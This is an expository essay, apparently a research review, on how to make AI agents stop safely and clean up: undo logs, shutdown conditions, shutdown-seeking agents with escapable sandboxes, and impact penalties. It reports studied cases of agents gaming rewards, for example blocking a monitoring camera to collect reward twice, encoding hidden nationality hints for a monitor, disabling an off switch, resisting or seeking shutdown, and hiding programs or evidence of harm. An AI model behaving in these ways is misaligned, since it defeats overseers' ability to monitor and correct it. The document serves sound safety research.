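Demolishing a historic wall and deleting the only copy of a file also have no compensating step. *POLAR* (2026) recounts that in classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. By that definition, the notice is reversible only if the landlord's consent counts as one of those actions, and the agent can't give that consent.

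Undoing steps in reverse order helps only if the agent did them in a sensible order. Suppose it signed a new lease for a tenant and then gave notice on the old flat. To undo this, it first tries to withdraw the notice. If the old landlord refuses, it can stop there, and the tenant still has the new flat. But if it gave notice first and then signed, reverse order makes it cancel the new lease before it tries to withdraw the notice. If the old landlord then refuses, the tenant has no home. The saga guarantee assumes that every compensating step will succeed, which is a much safer assumption for database operations than for steps that need a landlord's consent.

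### AI agents with an undo log

Developers have recently adapted sagas to language-model agents, which book travel and make payments through software tools. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system that prepares a compensating step for each operation before work begins, then runs these steps in reverse order if the work fails. The system keeps each operation's inputs, outputs and intermediate reasoning, so it can compensate for an operation even if the agent that carried it out is no longer available. This matters after a stop command, because something other than the stopped agent has to undo the work. STRATUS, which *POLAR* also describes, similarly gives this job to a separate undo agent with a stack of past actions.

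In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating steps and their inputs, and an invented detail could leave the damage in place. RAC instead records every tool call in a permanent log. When a call fails, it retries, then looks for an alternative tool, and rolls everything back if both fail. To roll back, it matches each logged tool with one that undoes it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and takes the confirmation number from the log. It asks a language model to suggest the undoing tool only if neither the original tool's description nor the developer supplies one. Perera and colleagues report that, on complex problems in two benchmarks, RAC was at least 1.5 times better than recovery led by a language model, and sometimes 8 times or more, in both speed and the amount of text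 processed.

These tests involved tools that failed partway through a job, which differs slightly from a person ordering a stop. RAC also makes the risky assumption that a tool has no side effects if no other tool can be found to undo its action. That is correct for a tool that looks up train times. But if the agent has a tool for giving notice and none for withdrawing it, RAC would treat the notice as harmless and roll back everything else. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption that may need further work.

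The opposite default seems better for commitments. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classifies actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. The agent would then have to ask before giving notice. Bhatia and Neuman likewise argue that the confidence an agent needs before acting should depend mainly on whether anyone can reverse the action. They add that a system that asks too often trains people to approve requests without reading them, so designers can't simply require approval for every action.

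Even a good undo log doesn't settle who may use it after a stop. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes an operating layer for agents, treats any compensating action on an outside service as a separate operation that needs its own authorization. This suits cases where people stopped the agent because they distrusted it, but the tenant must wait until somebody authorizes the repair. Bhatia and Neuman would grant that authorization in advance by writing the compensating action into the *capability token*, the digital credential that permits the original payment. In their own example, this would have recovered the deposit only if the agency had agreed to refund it. They also suspect, without data, that easy and reliable recovery would tempt developers to weaken the checks that come before an action.

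Freezing an agent and restarting it later can cause it to repeat an action. If the agent paid the deposit but stopped before recording the payment, it may pay again after restarting. *Agent libOS* mentions systems that prevent such duplicates by giving every request a fixed identity and keeping a lasting record of completed ones.

Few designs cover any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. It found none that measured how well a system reverses its tools' effects after the authority behind them has lapsed, as happens when an agent stops.

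### A stop that does no harm

Carey and Everitt turn the demand for a harmless stop into a formal condition on everything the agent does beforehand. Their definition of a controllable agent has three parts:

- **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the agent and its subagents shut down.
- **Vigilance.** The agent makes sure that the human requests shutdown whenever stopping would be better, on the information the human has, than letting the agent continue.
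- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down never leaves the human with negative expected utility.

In symbols, caution requires

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

where $U$ is the human's utility, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $S=0$ means that shutdown happens. Zero stands for a neutral outcome.

Together the three conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever stopping is better, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good. So the expected result is never worse than shutdown, and under the caution condition, shutdown is never worse than zero.

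An agent that isn't cautious could obey every order and still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. The agent in the house move does this by accident. Once it has given notice on the tenant's home, the tenant may let it continue despite disliking how it works, because stopping it would be worse.

Suppose a completed move is worth 500 to the tenant and staying put is worth 0. Signing the new lease before giving notice costs 50 in overlapping rent. If the agent signs first and then stops, the tenant can give notice a little late and still end up with 400, but if it gives notice first and then stops, the tenant loses 2,000.

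| Order of steps | Agent finishes | Agent stops halfway | Average with a 1% chance of a stop | Cautious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, then new lease | 500 | −2,000 | 475 | No |
| New lease, then notice | 450 | 400 | 449.5 | Yes |

An agent that maximises the tenant's average utility gives notice first whenever the chance of shutdown is below about 2%. Caution rules this out however unlikely shutdown is, because the condition depends only on what follows if shutdown happens. It also covers harm that arrives after the agent's episode has ended, since $U$ belongs to the tenant and has no cut-off at $T$. A bounded agent that had to satisfy the condition would therefore have to take the tenant's later homelessness into account.

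An agent that had to keep the shutdown value above zero at every moment could never lay a building's foundations, because half a building is usually worth less to its owner than the money already spent on it. Carey and Everitt note that zero can stand for whatever level people require, so the owner could agree in advance to a fixed loss. The condition also applies to an average, so the agent could take a 1 in 20 chance of costing the tenant 2,000 if the other outcomes were good enough. Carey and Everitt assume that $U$ already includes any dislike of such risks.

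The largest difficulty is supplying $U$. Carey and Everitt point out that if designers had the human's true utility function, they could build an agent to maximise it and would need a stop button much less. In practice they would have to approximate caution, perhaps with an impact penalty that favours small or reversible effects. For leases and similar contracts, a rough rule might cover most cases: the agent never gives up an old arrangement until the new one is in place.

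European law contains a looser version of the same requirement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to build high-risk AI systems so that their overseers can interrupt them, with a stop button or something similar, and have them "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the Act does not define a safe state. Its high-risk list includes safety components in the electricity supply, which is Carey and Everitt's example of a system where simply switching off might be dangerous. An assistant that arranges house moves would probably not be on the list.

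### When other people have joined in

Other people can come to have a stake in what an agent starts. In Holtman's example, the agent that runs the car factory founds and pays for a hobby club, where people meet to have fun and build petrol engines for its cars. The public then decides that nobody should build petrol cars any more, and people press the button that ends petrol production. The agent will probably stop paying the club. Holtman asks whether the agent also has the right to disband the club, and whether it has to stop the members if they start a new one with their own money.

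If the agent had set up the subsidy as a standing order, freezing would leave it running, and the factory would go on paying for engines it can't use. Undoing would close a club whose members have done nothing wrong. It seems reasonable to end the payments with some notice and leave the club alone. An agent with a goal such as "stop all petrol-engine production that I caused" might not do this, because the new club would not exist without the old one.

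Holtman proposes boundaries modelled on property rights. Under them, "stop" could mean reducing basic physical quantities, such as motion and the rate at which energy changes form, in the part of the world the agent owns. This gives a fairly clear answer for a factory floor. The club's workshop would lie outside the boundary if the members owned it. A lease is harder to place because the tenant and the landlord both have rights in it and the agent has none. The agent created the problem entirely in other people's property, so a rule that limits its duties to its own property would let it leave the problem unresolved.

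### Agents that want to be shut down

In the proposals above, shutdown interrupts whatever the agent was trying to do. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead suggest making shutdown the agent's only final goal. People then block the agent from shutting down until it has done useful work. For example, they might keep the off button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and open the safe in return for completed tasks. If the agent learns to break such locks, it opens the safe and switches itself off instead of using the skill against anyone.

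If an agent like this cracks the lock between the two leases, it stops there, because its goal doesn't include the state of its work or the tenant's home. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers a variant in which the agent pursues a useful secondary objective only if it can't shut down. He initially presents an early shutdown as harmless, which is plausible for a system under test but not for one with open commitments. He later discusses a larger version of the problem, in which people come to depend on a system, perhaps for their survival, and it eventually works out how to switch itself off. As a partial remedy, he suggests ways to shut down that a system would find either immediately or never.

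The agent might also leave things behind to make sure that it stays off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this danger is smaller when the goal is shutdown than with most other goals. An agent that wants a thousand paperclips can always count them again, whereas an agent that wants to shut down permanently can take precautions only beforehand. But if the agent wants only a temporary shutdown, it might set up computer defences so that nobody can disable it for good while it is off. Conitzer worries that the agent might release other powerful AI systems to check that its shutdown has succeeded. Those systems would still be running after the agent stopped, and they would have a reason to resist removal.

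Goldstein and Robinson reply that an agent building a subagent faces the same risks as humans building an AI system. The subagent might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one dangerously, so the agent has a reason to make it safe, perhaps by giving it a shutdown goal too. This seems right for dangers that could prevent the agent's own shutdown. It is much less convincing for harm to other people after it shuts down, because an agent whose only goal is its own shutdown is indifferent to that harm. An episode bound would help a little, since the agent wouldn't care whether anyone switched it on again after $T$, but it would still have a reason to guard its shutdown until then.

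Conitzer would write a quick, graceful shutdown with little influence on the world into the agent's objective, and arrange its surroundings to make this easy. The agent works inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as people can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can break out and reach a simple, fast off button between the two. For example, developers could tell the agent about a public website and shut it down as soon as it manages a single visit. An agent that had just gained unrestricted internet access could then reach its goal immediately, without preparing anything elaborate.

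Conitzer is candid about how much could go wrong:

- An agent that people have trained to complete every objective might put off its shutdown to finish the secondary one first, perhaps making major changes to the world on the way.
- If its goal is to press the button, it might find a way to press it without shutting down. If its goal is to shut down by any means, it might choose a destructive one.
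- It might help similar systems to shut down before it does so itself, on the reasoning that they would then probably do the same for it.
- Developers might respond to each early shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, until the agent can do something dangerous before it can reach the button.

Conitzer also sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous system. It assumes that systems always gain the abilities needed to escape the inner sandbox before they gain dangerous ones, and that developers test a system at that intermediate level before building anything stronger. It also assumes that this system presses the button immediately, and that developers then stop making more capable ones. He describes these assumptions as rather strong, and offers the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof.

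Stopping quickly and stopping gracefully also conflict once an agent has work in progress outside both sandboxes. An agent halfway through arranging a house move can press the button instantly, but to withdraw the notice given to the landlord, it has to wait for the landlord to reply.

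## Can a penalty on the final state make an agent clean up?

An agent that reaches the planned end of its episode has usually had time to clean up, but its objective gives it no reason to. Designers could add a term to the objective that depends on the final state, so that a barrel still standing at step $T$ lowers the score. Battery planners do this when they assign a value to the charge left at the end of the planning period. For most other work, the final state is much harder to value.

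### The exact terminal value

The most thorough version credits the agent, at the end of the episode, with all the reward that anyone could expect to follow. Write $V_\pi(s)$ for the discounted total of all rewards that an agent with policy $\pi$ expects after state $s$. The Bellman equation, a basic identity in reinforcement learning, splits this total into the next reward and the value of the next state:

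$$V_\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_{t+1}+\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Starting from the first state $s_0$ and substituting the equation into itself $T$ times gives

$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t+\gamma^{T}V_\pi(s_T)\right]$$

The left side is the objective of a discounting agent with no end point. The right side is the discounted reward within the episode plus a *terminal value*, which stands for everything after it. So an agent that receives exactly this terminal value ranks policies as an agent with no end point would. Pardo and colleagues write the value of a state in this form, and their correction for the hopping robot was an estimate of the last term.

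A penalty on the final state makes the agent dispose of the barrel. If the barrel will leak five steps after the episode and do 100 points of damage, leaving it gives the final state a value of −96.1 at a discount factor of 0.99. That loss is far larger than the 3 points the agent would lose by disposing of it.

But the terminal value also cancels the bound. Suppose a program hidden on a server would earn 50 points after the episode. A bounded agent won't give up any points to install it, but an agent with the exact terminal value would give up almost 50. That agent would also value money and access to other machines for the same reason. The designers added the bound to make such things worthless to the agent.

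Designers could soften this by calculating the terminal value as though the agent stops at $T$ and people take over. The agent would then gain nothing by staying switched on, but it would still gain by leaving the hidden program behind. Designers could also use the final state only to subtract points, never to add them. This removes the reward for extra resources, unless the agent can use them to cancel out damage elsewhere. Neither change fills gaps in the reward function, so if that function omits the neighbour's well, the terminal value omits it too.

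### Measuring change instead of value

An impact penalty is a narrower substitute. It subtracts points according to how far the agent has changed the world, whether or not the change will affect later rewards. For a bounded agent, the objective becomes

$$J_b(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t-b\,d(s_T;s'_T)\right]$$

Here $s'_T$ is the *baseline*, the state the designers compare the actual state to. The *deviation measure* $d$ quantifies the difference, and the weight $b$ sets how many points the agent loses per unit of difference.

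Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the baseline from the deviation measure because each causes a different kind of bad behaviour. They use a vase and an omelette to illustrate the purpose of the penalty's weight. Breaking a vase on the shortest route saves an agent only a little time, so a moderate penalty makes it walk around the vase. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which a flat ban on irreversible actions would forbid, but the reward for the omelette should outweigh the same moderate penalty.

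The proposed penalty applies at each step of the episode but counts each change only once, when the agent makes it. If the baseline were the starting state, a barrel that stands on the site for ten steps would be counted ten times. A penalty only on the final state counts whatever is still there at $T$, so the agent can make a mess during the episode without being penalized if it cleans up by then.

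### Three versions of the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had much larger changes in mind than a barrel. They wanted to stop a very powerful system from transforming the world to make a few more paperclips. Their objective is

$$U=u-\mu R$$

where $u$ rewards the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ is the weight. The task reward has an upper limit and the penalty has none, so the system can't pay for enormous impact with an enormous gain.

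The baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the system on. To make this a real possibility, the start signal runs through a wire in an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Write $X$ for the signal getting through and $\neg X$ for its failing. The designers describe each possible world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of perhaps billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One possible penalty is the largest difference that switching the system on makes to the probability of any such list:

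$$R=\max_w\left|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\right|$$

The hope is that no system could gain great power without changing some of the measurements, even if they don't matter in themselves. But a leaking barrel might not change any of them unless someone had thought to measure the soil under the site.

Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* is easier to calculate in a small world. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily an agent in state $x$ could reach state $y$. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and $\gamma_r^n$ if the trip takes $n$ steps. If the world has $n$ possible states, $y_1$ to $y_n$, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all of them:

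$$d(s_T;s'_T)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\;R(s'_T;y_j)-R(s_T;y_j)\bigr)$$

An earlier kind of measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. Any irreversible action brought the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was the same as for breaking one. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred.

The penalty for leaving the barrel is still very small. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, so distance doesn't matter, a barrel the agent could still remove makes no state unreachable and adds no penalty. With $\gamma_r=0.99$ and a removal that takes five steps, the average loss of reachability is at most $1-0.99^5$, or about 0.049. The penalty's weight would have to exceed 61 before the agent gave up 3 points to avoid that loss. The leak would reduce reachability far more, but it happens after the final state.

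*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a 2020 paper from the same group at DeepMind, turns the penalty into a reward for leaving the world usable. The researchers imagine that the agent will receive another task, unknown for now, in whatever surroundings it leaves. Each possible task $i$ consists of reaching one goal state, and $F(i)$ is its probability. The extra reward in state $s$ is

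$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s),\qquad V_i^*(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that the best policy needs to reach the goal. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 in the final state and $1-\gamma$ before it, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the agent receives the reward in full at the end and a hundredth of it at each earlier step.

This is also a terminal value, but for a range of unknown tasks instead of the agent's own. By itself, it would still encourage the agent to take control of anything that might be useful later. In the researchers' example, an agent takes food away from somebody who is eating it, because a future task might involve the food.

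A baseline prevents this. A second, imaginary agent starts from the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, and the real agent gets credit for a future task only when both have reached the goal. If the goal is 10 steps from the actual state and 20 from the baseline, the credit is $0.99^{20}=0.82$ rather than $0.99^{10}=0.90$. Making the world more convenient than it would have been therefore earns no extra credit, which removes the main incentive to hoard resources. The paper proves that in a world without chance events, doing nothing already earns the highest possible extra reward, so the agent acts only for the sake of its task. It leaves worlds with chance events to future work.

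### What the gridworld experiments showed

The 2020 experiments took place on small grids, where a simple learning agent could move in four directions or stay put. In one, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a diner, and the agent could take the dish off the belt on the way to its goal. In others, the agent had to break a vase or push a box into a corner, where it could not be retrieved, to take the shortest route. The hardest grids had two or three coins to collect and the same number of boxes, which the agent might wedge against a wall.

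The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode. The reversibility reward was based only on whether agents could still return to the starting state. The exact agents calculated the future-task reward directly, and the approximate ones estimated it with a small neural network.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
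| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks without baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward failed with the coins because a coin disappears when the agent collects it. The agent lost the whole reward with its first coin and then had no reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-task reward with a baseline avoided both problems, at least in its exact form.

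This is early work on very small worlds. The agents practised on the same grid for between 50,000 and a million episodes, and the exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The grids tested whether agents avoid damage. None required an agent to make a mess to do its task and then clear it up, so the results only indirectly support a penalty meant to make an agent remove barrels.

### How heavy should the penalty be?

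Suppose the finished chemical batch unavoidably changes the world by 1 unit, and the barrel adds another unit. Leaving the barrel then scores $10-2b$, removing it scores $7-b$, and doing nothing scores 0.

| Weight $b$ | Leave the barrel | Remove it | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | leaves it |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | removes it |
| 8 | −6 | −1 | 0 | does nothing |

The agent works and cleans up only if $b$ is between 3 and 7. Below 3 the penalty is smaller than the loss from disposal, and above 7 it outweighs the value of the job. A very small weight is still useful where cleaning up involves no loss, because the agent would otherwise be indifferent between cleaning up and not.

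In general, let the job pay $P$, disposal cost $c$, the work change the world by $w$ units and the barrel add $x$. The weight has to satisfy

$$\frac{c}{x}<b<\frac{P-c}{w}$$

There may be no weight that makes the agent both work and clean up. If the work unavoidably changes the world by 3 units instead of 1, no value of $b$ is suitable, because the agent removes the barrel only if $b$ is above 3, and it prefers working and cleaning up to doing nothing only if $b$ is below 2.33. If the designers lower $b$ from a high value, the agent does nothing until $b$ falls below 2.5, and then it does the work and leaves the barrel behind.

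Armstrong and Levinstein foresaw this problem. The obvious way to set the weight on their penalty is to start very high and lower it until the system does something useful. They warn that a million reductions could be harmless and the next could take the system straight from inaction to danger. They also suspect that a safe setting often doesn't exist, since news alone that an advanced AI system had acted might influence economic policy and later AI research.

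In experiments, researchers can look for a good weight by trial. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. That works for comparing penalties, but designers who had such a measure for a real job could reward it directly. The 2020 experiments used a more practical rule, taking the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. If the task here means collecting the payment of 10, the rule gives a weight just under 7, and the agent removes the barrel. In the case with no good weight, the rule gives a value just under 2.5, and the agent collects its payment and leaves the barrel. The designers would see no sign of this failure during tuning.

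### Adjusting the weight as the agent works

Researchers have been slow to apply the idea to language models. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on the side effects of language-model agents addresses them at evaluation time. For example, researchers replace an agent's real tools with simulated ones to see whether it does anything risky.

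An exception is Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who adjust the weight automatically while the agent is at work. Their penalty builds on *attainable utility preservation*, a relative of relative reachability that measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. In place of those goals they use scores $q_i$ from several overseers, which may be weaker AI models. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action $a_0$:

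$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

The agent picks the action with the highest $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. After each action, somebody reports a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the loss rate that the operators are willing to accept and $\eta$ is the step size.

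Suppose the agent does the barrel job repeatedly, and each abandoned barrel counts as a loss of 1. The weight starts at 0, with a step size of 0.5 and a target of 0.1, so each abandoned barrel raises it by 0.45 and each clean job lowers it by 0.05. After seven abandoned barrels the weight reaches 3.15, and the agent starts disposing of them. The weight then drifts back to 3, after which the agent leaves about one barrel in ten. Nobody had to know the figures 3 and 7 in advance.

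Overman and Bayati also prove that the agent always takes the default action when the weight is above a threshold, which is the largest ratio of usefulness gained to deviation. The ratio is 10/2 for leaving the barrel and 7/1 for removing it, so the threshold is 7, as in the table. With these settings, their theorem limits the loss rate over the first $n$ jobs to $0.1+15/n$, which is 20% after 150 jobs. If reports of a loss arrive up to $D$ rounds late, the limit rises by $D/n$.

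The tests of the method used text adventure games in which people had labelled each choice for harm, deception and other violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, an unconstrained player committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was about the same, at 55.5. A target of 5% cut the rate to 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by always choosing the least harmful option.

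These results are good evidence that a controller can find a workable weight, but they don't test cleaning up, because the violations were choices within a story and not things left behind at the end. The method also corrects the weight only after harm has been observed. Starting the weight at 7 would avoid the first seven barrels, but after about 80 clean jobs the weight would have drifted down to 3 and the agent would begin leaving one barrel in ten. With a target of zero, the weight would never come down, so a few unusual jobs could leave it too high for all the ordinary ones. Overman and Bayati say that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method is reasonable for managing barrels if leaving one in ten is tolerable, but not for managing anything where a single loss would be unacceptable.

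### Which changes should count?

Even with a good weight, the penalty doesn't distinguish the finished batch from the barrel, so the agent can save points by undoing either. Suppose $b$ is 5, the agent receives its 10 points as soon as the batch is ready, and destroying the batch costs 1 point. If the agent removes the barrel and keeps the batch, it scores $10-3-5=2$. If it removes the barrel and then destroys the batch, it scores $10-3-1=6$.

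Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour in a grid where the agent earned 50 points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the agent did nothing, the vase would fall and break. When the penalty used that outcome as its baseline, agents trained with several versions of it took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back.

Lindner and colleagues call this undesirable offsetting. They contrast it with desirable offsetting, such as closing the front door to protect the vase in the house. Cleaning up is also desirable offsetting, so a baseline that removes all offsetting would remove the reason to clean up.

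Designers can discourage the agent from destroying the batch by rewarding the agent for it only if it still exists at $T$. Lindner and colleagues object to the broader proposal of rewarding every state in which the task is complete, for three reasons. Some tasks have no single finished state. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects. An agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done also has a reason to avoid shutdown.

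The penalty can also give the agent a reason to delay or cause an early stop. Suppose the agent has its 10 points but hasn't yet removed the barrel. If a stop now brings the full penalty, the agent ends with 0 instead of the 2 it could have had by removing the barrel, so it has a reason to delay the stop. If the designers waive the penalty after an early stop, it ends with 10 and has a reason to get itself stopped. A penalty of exactly 8 would make it indifferent, but the right penalty changes as the work goes on. Soares and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to balance the two utilities of an agent with a stop button.

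Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the intended result from the penalty. For example, a system might recommend one stock out of a thousand, with the stock picked at random if nobody switches the system on. The designers then compare only worlds in which the recommended stock turns out to be the best. A lucky random pick could have produced such a world without the system, so the good advice isn't penalized, but any other influence still is. This works when people can describe the result they want. A simpler version exempts the system's whole message, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message itself could still be very dangerous.

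The choice of baseline also determines whether the agent tries to stop changes it didn't cause. If the designers compare the final state with the starting state, and a neighbour takes down an old fence during the episode, the agent is penalised for the missing fence and so has a reason to stop the neighbour. In the sushi grid, agents with this baseline and relative reachability took the diner's food off the belt. Comparing the final state instead with what would have happened had the agent done nothing solved that problem.

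Doing nothing isn't always a harmless standard, though. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where inaction means a crash. On the chemical site, the agent might be running a pump that keeps a cellar dry. The cellar would flood if the agent did nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it flood.

If the baseline is reset at the start of each episode, a barrel left yesterday is part of today's baseline, so today's agent has no reason to remove it. If the deviation measure counts every change, including improvements, the agent would lose points for removing it. Designers could count only losses, as relative reachability does, but in one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, some penalties that counted only losses led the agent to disable its off switch, while the versions that counted changes in both directions did not.

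Finally, almost everything an agent does changes something. Moving across a room alters the air, and eventually the weather. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent able to predict such effects would face a large penalty for any action. It would do nothing unless the penalty's weight were so small that real damage was barely penalized either. Coarser measurements help, but someone still has to decide which changes are bad. The barrel example builds in that decision by assigning the barrel 1 unit. The same measurement would have assigned 1 unit to a barrel of rainwater, and the agent would have given up 3 points to haul it away.

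### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

In MONA, the one-step training method of Farquhar and colleagues, the overseer makes that decision, because the score for each action includes the overseer's estimate of its later effects. Suppose the agent's last choice is between stopping with the barrel in place and disposing of it first. An overseer who is sure the barrel will leak scores stopping at about −100, so the agent disposes of it. An overseer who puts the chance of a leak at 2% scores stopping at −2, so the agent leaves the barrel, which is right if disposal would lower the score by 3. The agent loses no points for the finished batch, and nobody has to choose a penalty weight between two unknown limits. But the overseer has to score stopping as an action, because failing to clean up is an omission and might otherwise go unjudged.

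The overseer's estimate is also a terminal value, for an episode one step long. If it always equalled the discounted reward that the best possible policy would go on to earn, then by the Bellman equation the agent would again choose as if its episode had no end. The protection comes from the overseer making the estimate before anything has happened, so a plan to hide a program on a server earns approval only if the overseer thinks that hiding it is a good idea.

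Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a grid where a camera monitors a hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent was supposed to push in one box, but it could block the camera with a box and then collect the reward twice. They took the approval from the value function of a policy that doesn't cheat. The one-step agent behaved as intended, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed at the task. A somewhat longer horizon restored good behaviour, and a still longer one brought back the cheating. Like the penalty weight, the horizon has to be set between values at which the agent achieves nothing and values at which it does harm.

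Basing the approval on what actually happens can bring back the problem that the one-step method prevents. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality in the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The one-step method prevented this. But the hints returned when they let a frozen model finish each case and used the result as the approval, because a tone that revealed nationality to the frozen model now earned a higher score.

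An overseer who can't tell which barrels will leak can't fix this by waiting to see which ones do and scoring the agent afterwards, because that would reward the agent for keeping leaks out of the records. For example, the agent could bury the barrels where nobody takes samples.

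## What if the harm is not yet visible when the episode ends?

When the episode ends at step $T$, the barrel stands on a dry floor. It will leak five steps later, but a penalty that counts only spills is still zero, so the agent leaves the barrel and keeps its 10 points. Counting the barrel itself as a unit of change would solve the problem, but only if somebody already knows that the barrel is dangerous.

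Sometimes the final state contains a warning sign that the measure doesn't include. If the waste has thinned the barrel's wall to 1 millimetre and removes another 0.2 millimetres at each step, anyone with a gauge can work out that the barrel will fail in five steps. The designers then only need to add wall thickness to what they measure.

A gauge doesn't help if the agent's world model can't connect thin walls with leaks. This is especially likely for an episode-bounded agent that learns from its own experience. If every leak happens after the episode ends, the agent may never have observed one, and its model may predict that barrels last forever. Somebody has to supply the missing knowledge, for example from records of what happened to old barrels.

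The harm may also depend on events that haven't happened yet. Suppose the barrel will hold unless there is a hard frost. No measurement at step $T$ can settle whether it will leak, and even a very good model can give only a probability.

### Looking past the end

Designers can use a model of the site to simulate what happens after the final state, which is called a *rollout*, and penalise the spills it predicts as well as those already on the floor. The table assumes that the model is accurate and that the agent loses 100 points for a predicted spill.

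| What the penalty covers | Predicted spill | Score for leaving | Score for disposing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state only | No | 10 | 7 | leaves |
| Four-step rollout | No | 10 | 7 | leaves |
| Five-step rollout | Yes | −90 | 7 | disposes |

A rollout of fixed length only moves the cut-off from $T$ to a later step, so the agent can still gain by delaying the harm past the new cut-off. If a coat of paint takes 1 point off the score and postpones the leak by one step, an agent facing the five-step rollout paints the barrel and scores 9.

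Krakovna and colleagues give a formula that has no such cut-off. It compares two rollouts at every future step, one from the actual state and one from the baseline, and gives later steps less weight. If $d_k$ is the difference between them after $k$ steps, a simple version of the penalty is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k d_k$$

Suppose a spill counts as a difference of 100 at every step from the leak onwards. The penalty for a leak after $n$ steps is $100\gamma^n$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is 95.1 for a leak after five steps and 94.1 after six, so the coat of paint no longer helps. The agent disposes of the barrel if the leak is up to 348 steps away, as the discounting agent did. This restores some of the foresight that the bound removed, but only for the penalty, so the agent still gets no reward for anything useful that happens after $T$.

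The model still has to be accurate for all those steps. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Nobody has such a model for a real chemical site.

### When the harm depends on chance

If the barrel might burst in a frost, a rollout can average over the possible weather. The agent then disposes of the barrel whenever the chance of a burst exceeds 3%, as its owner would want.

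Averages work less well when the harm might happen without the agent. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a room where, 10% of the time, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The designers want the agent not to interfere in those cases, and not to break the vase in the other 90%. But an agent that kept the person out and broke the vase itself 10% of the time would leave the average breakage rate unchanged. The paper therefore suggests comparing the agent's world with a baseline in which chance events turn out the same way. Designers can do this in a simulation by reusing the random numbers, but the paper doesn't offer a way to do it elsewhere.

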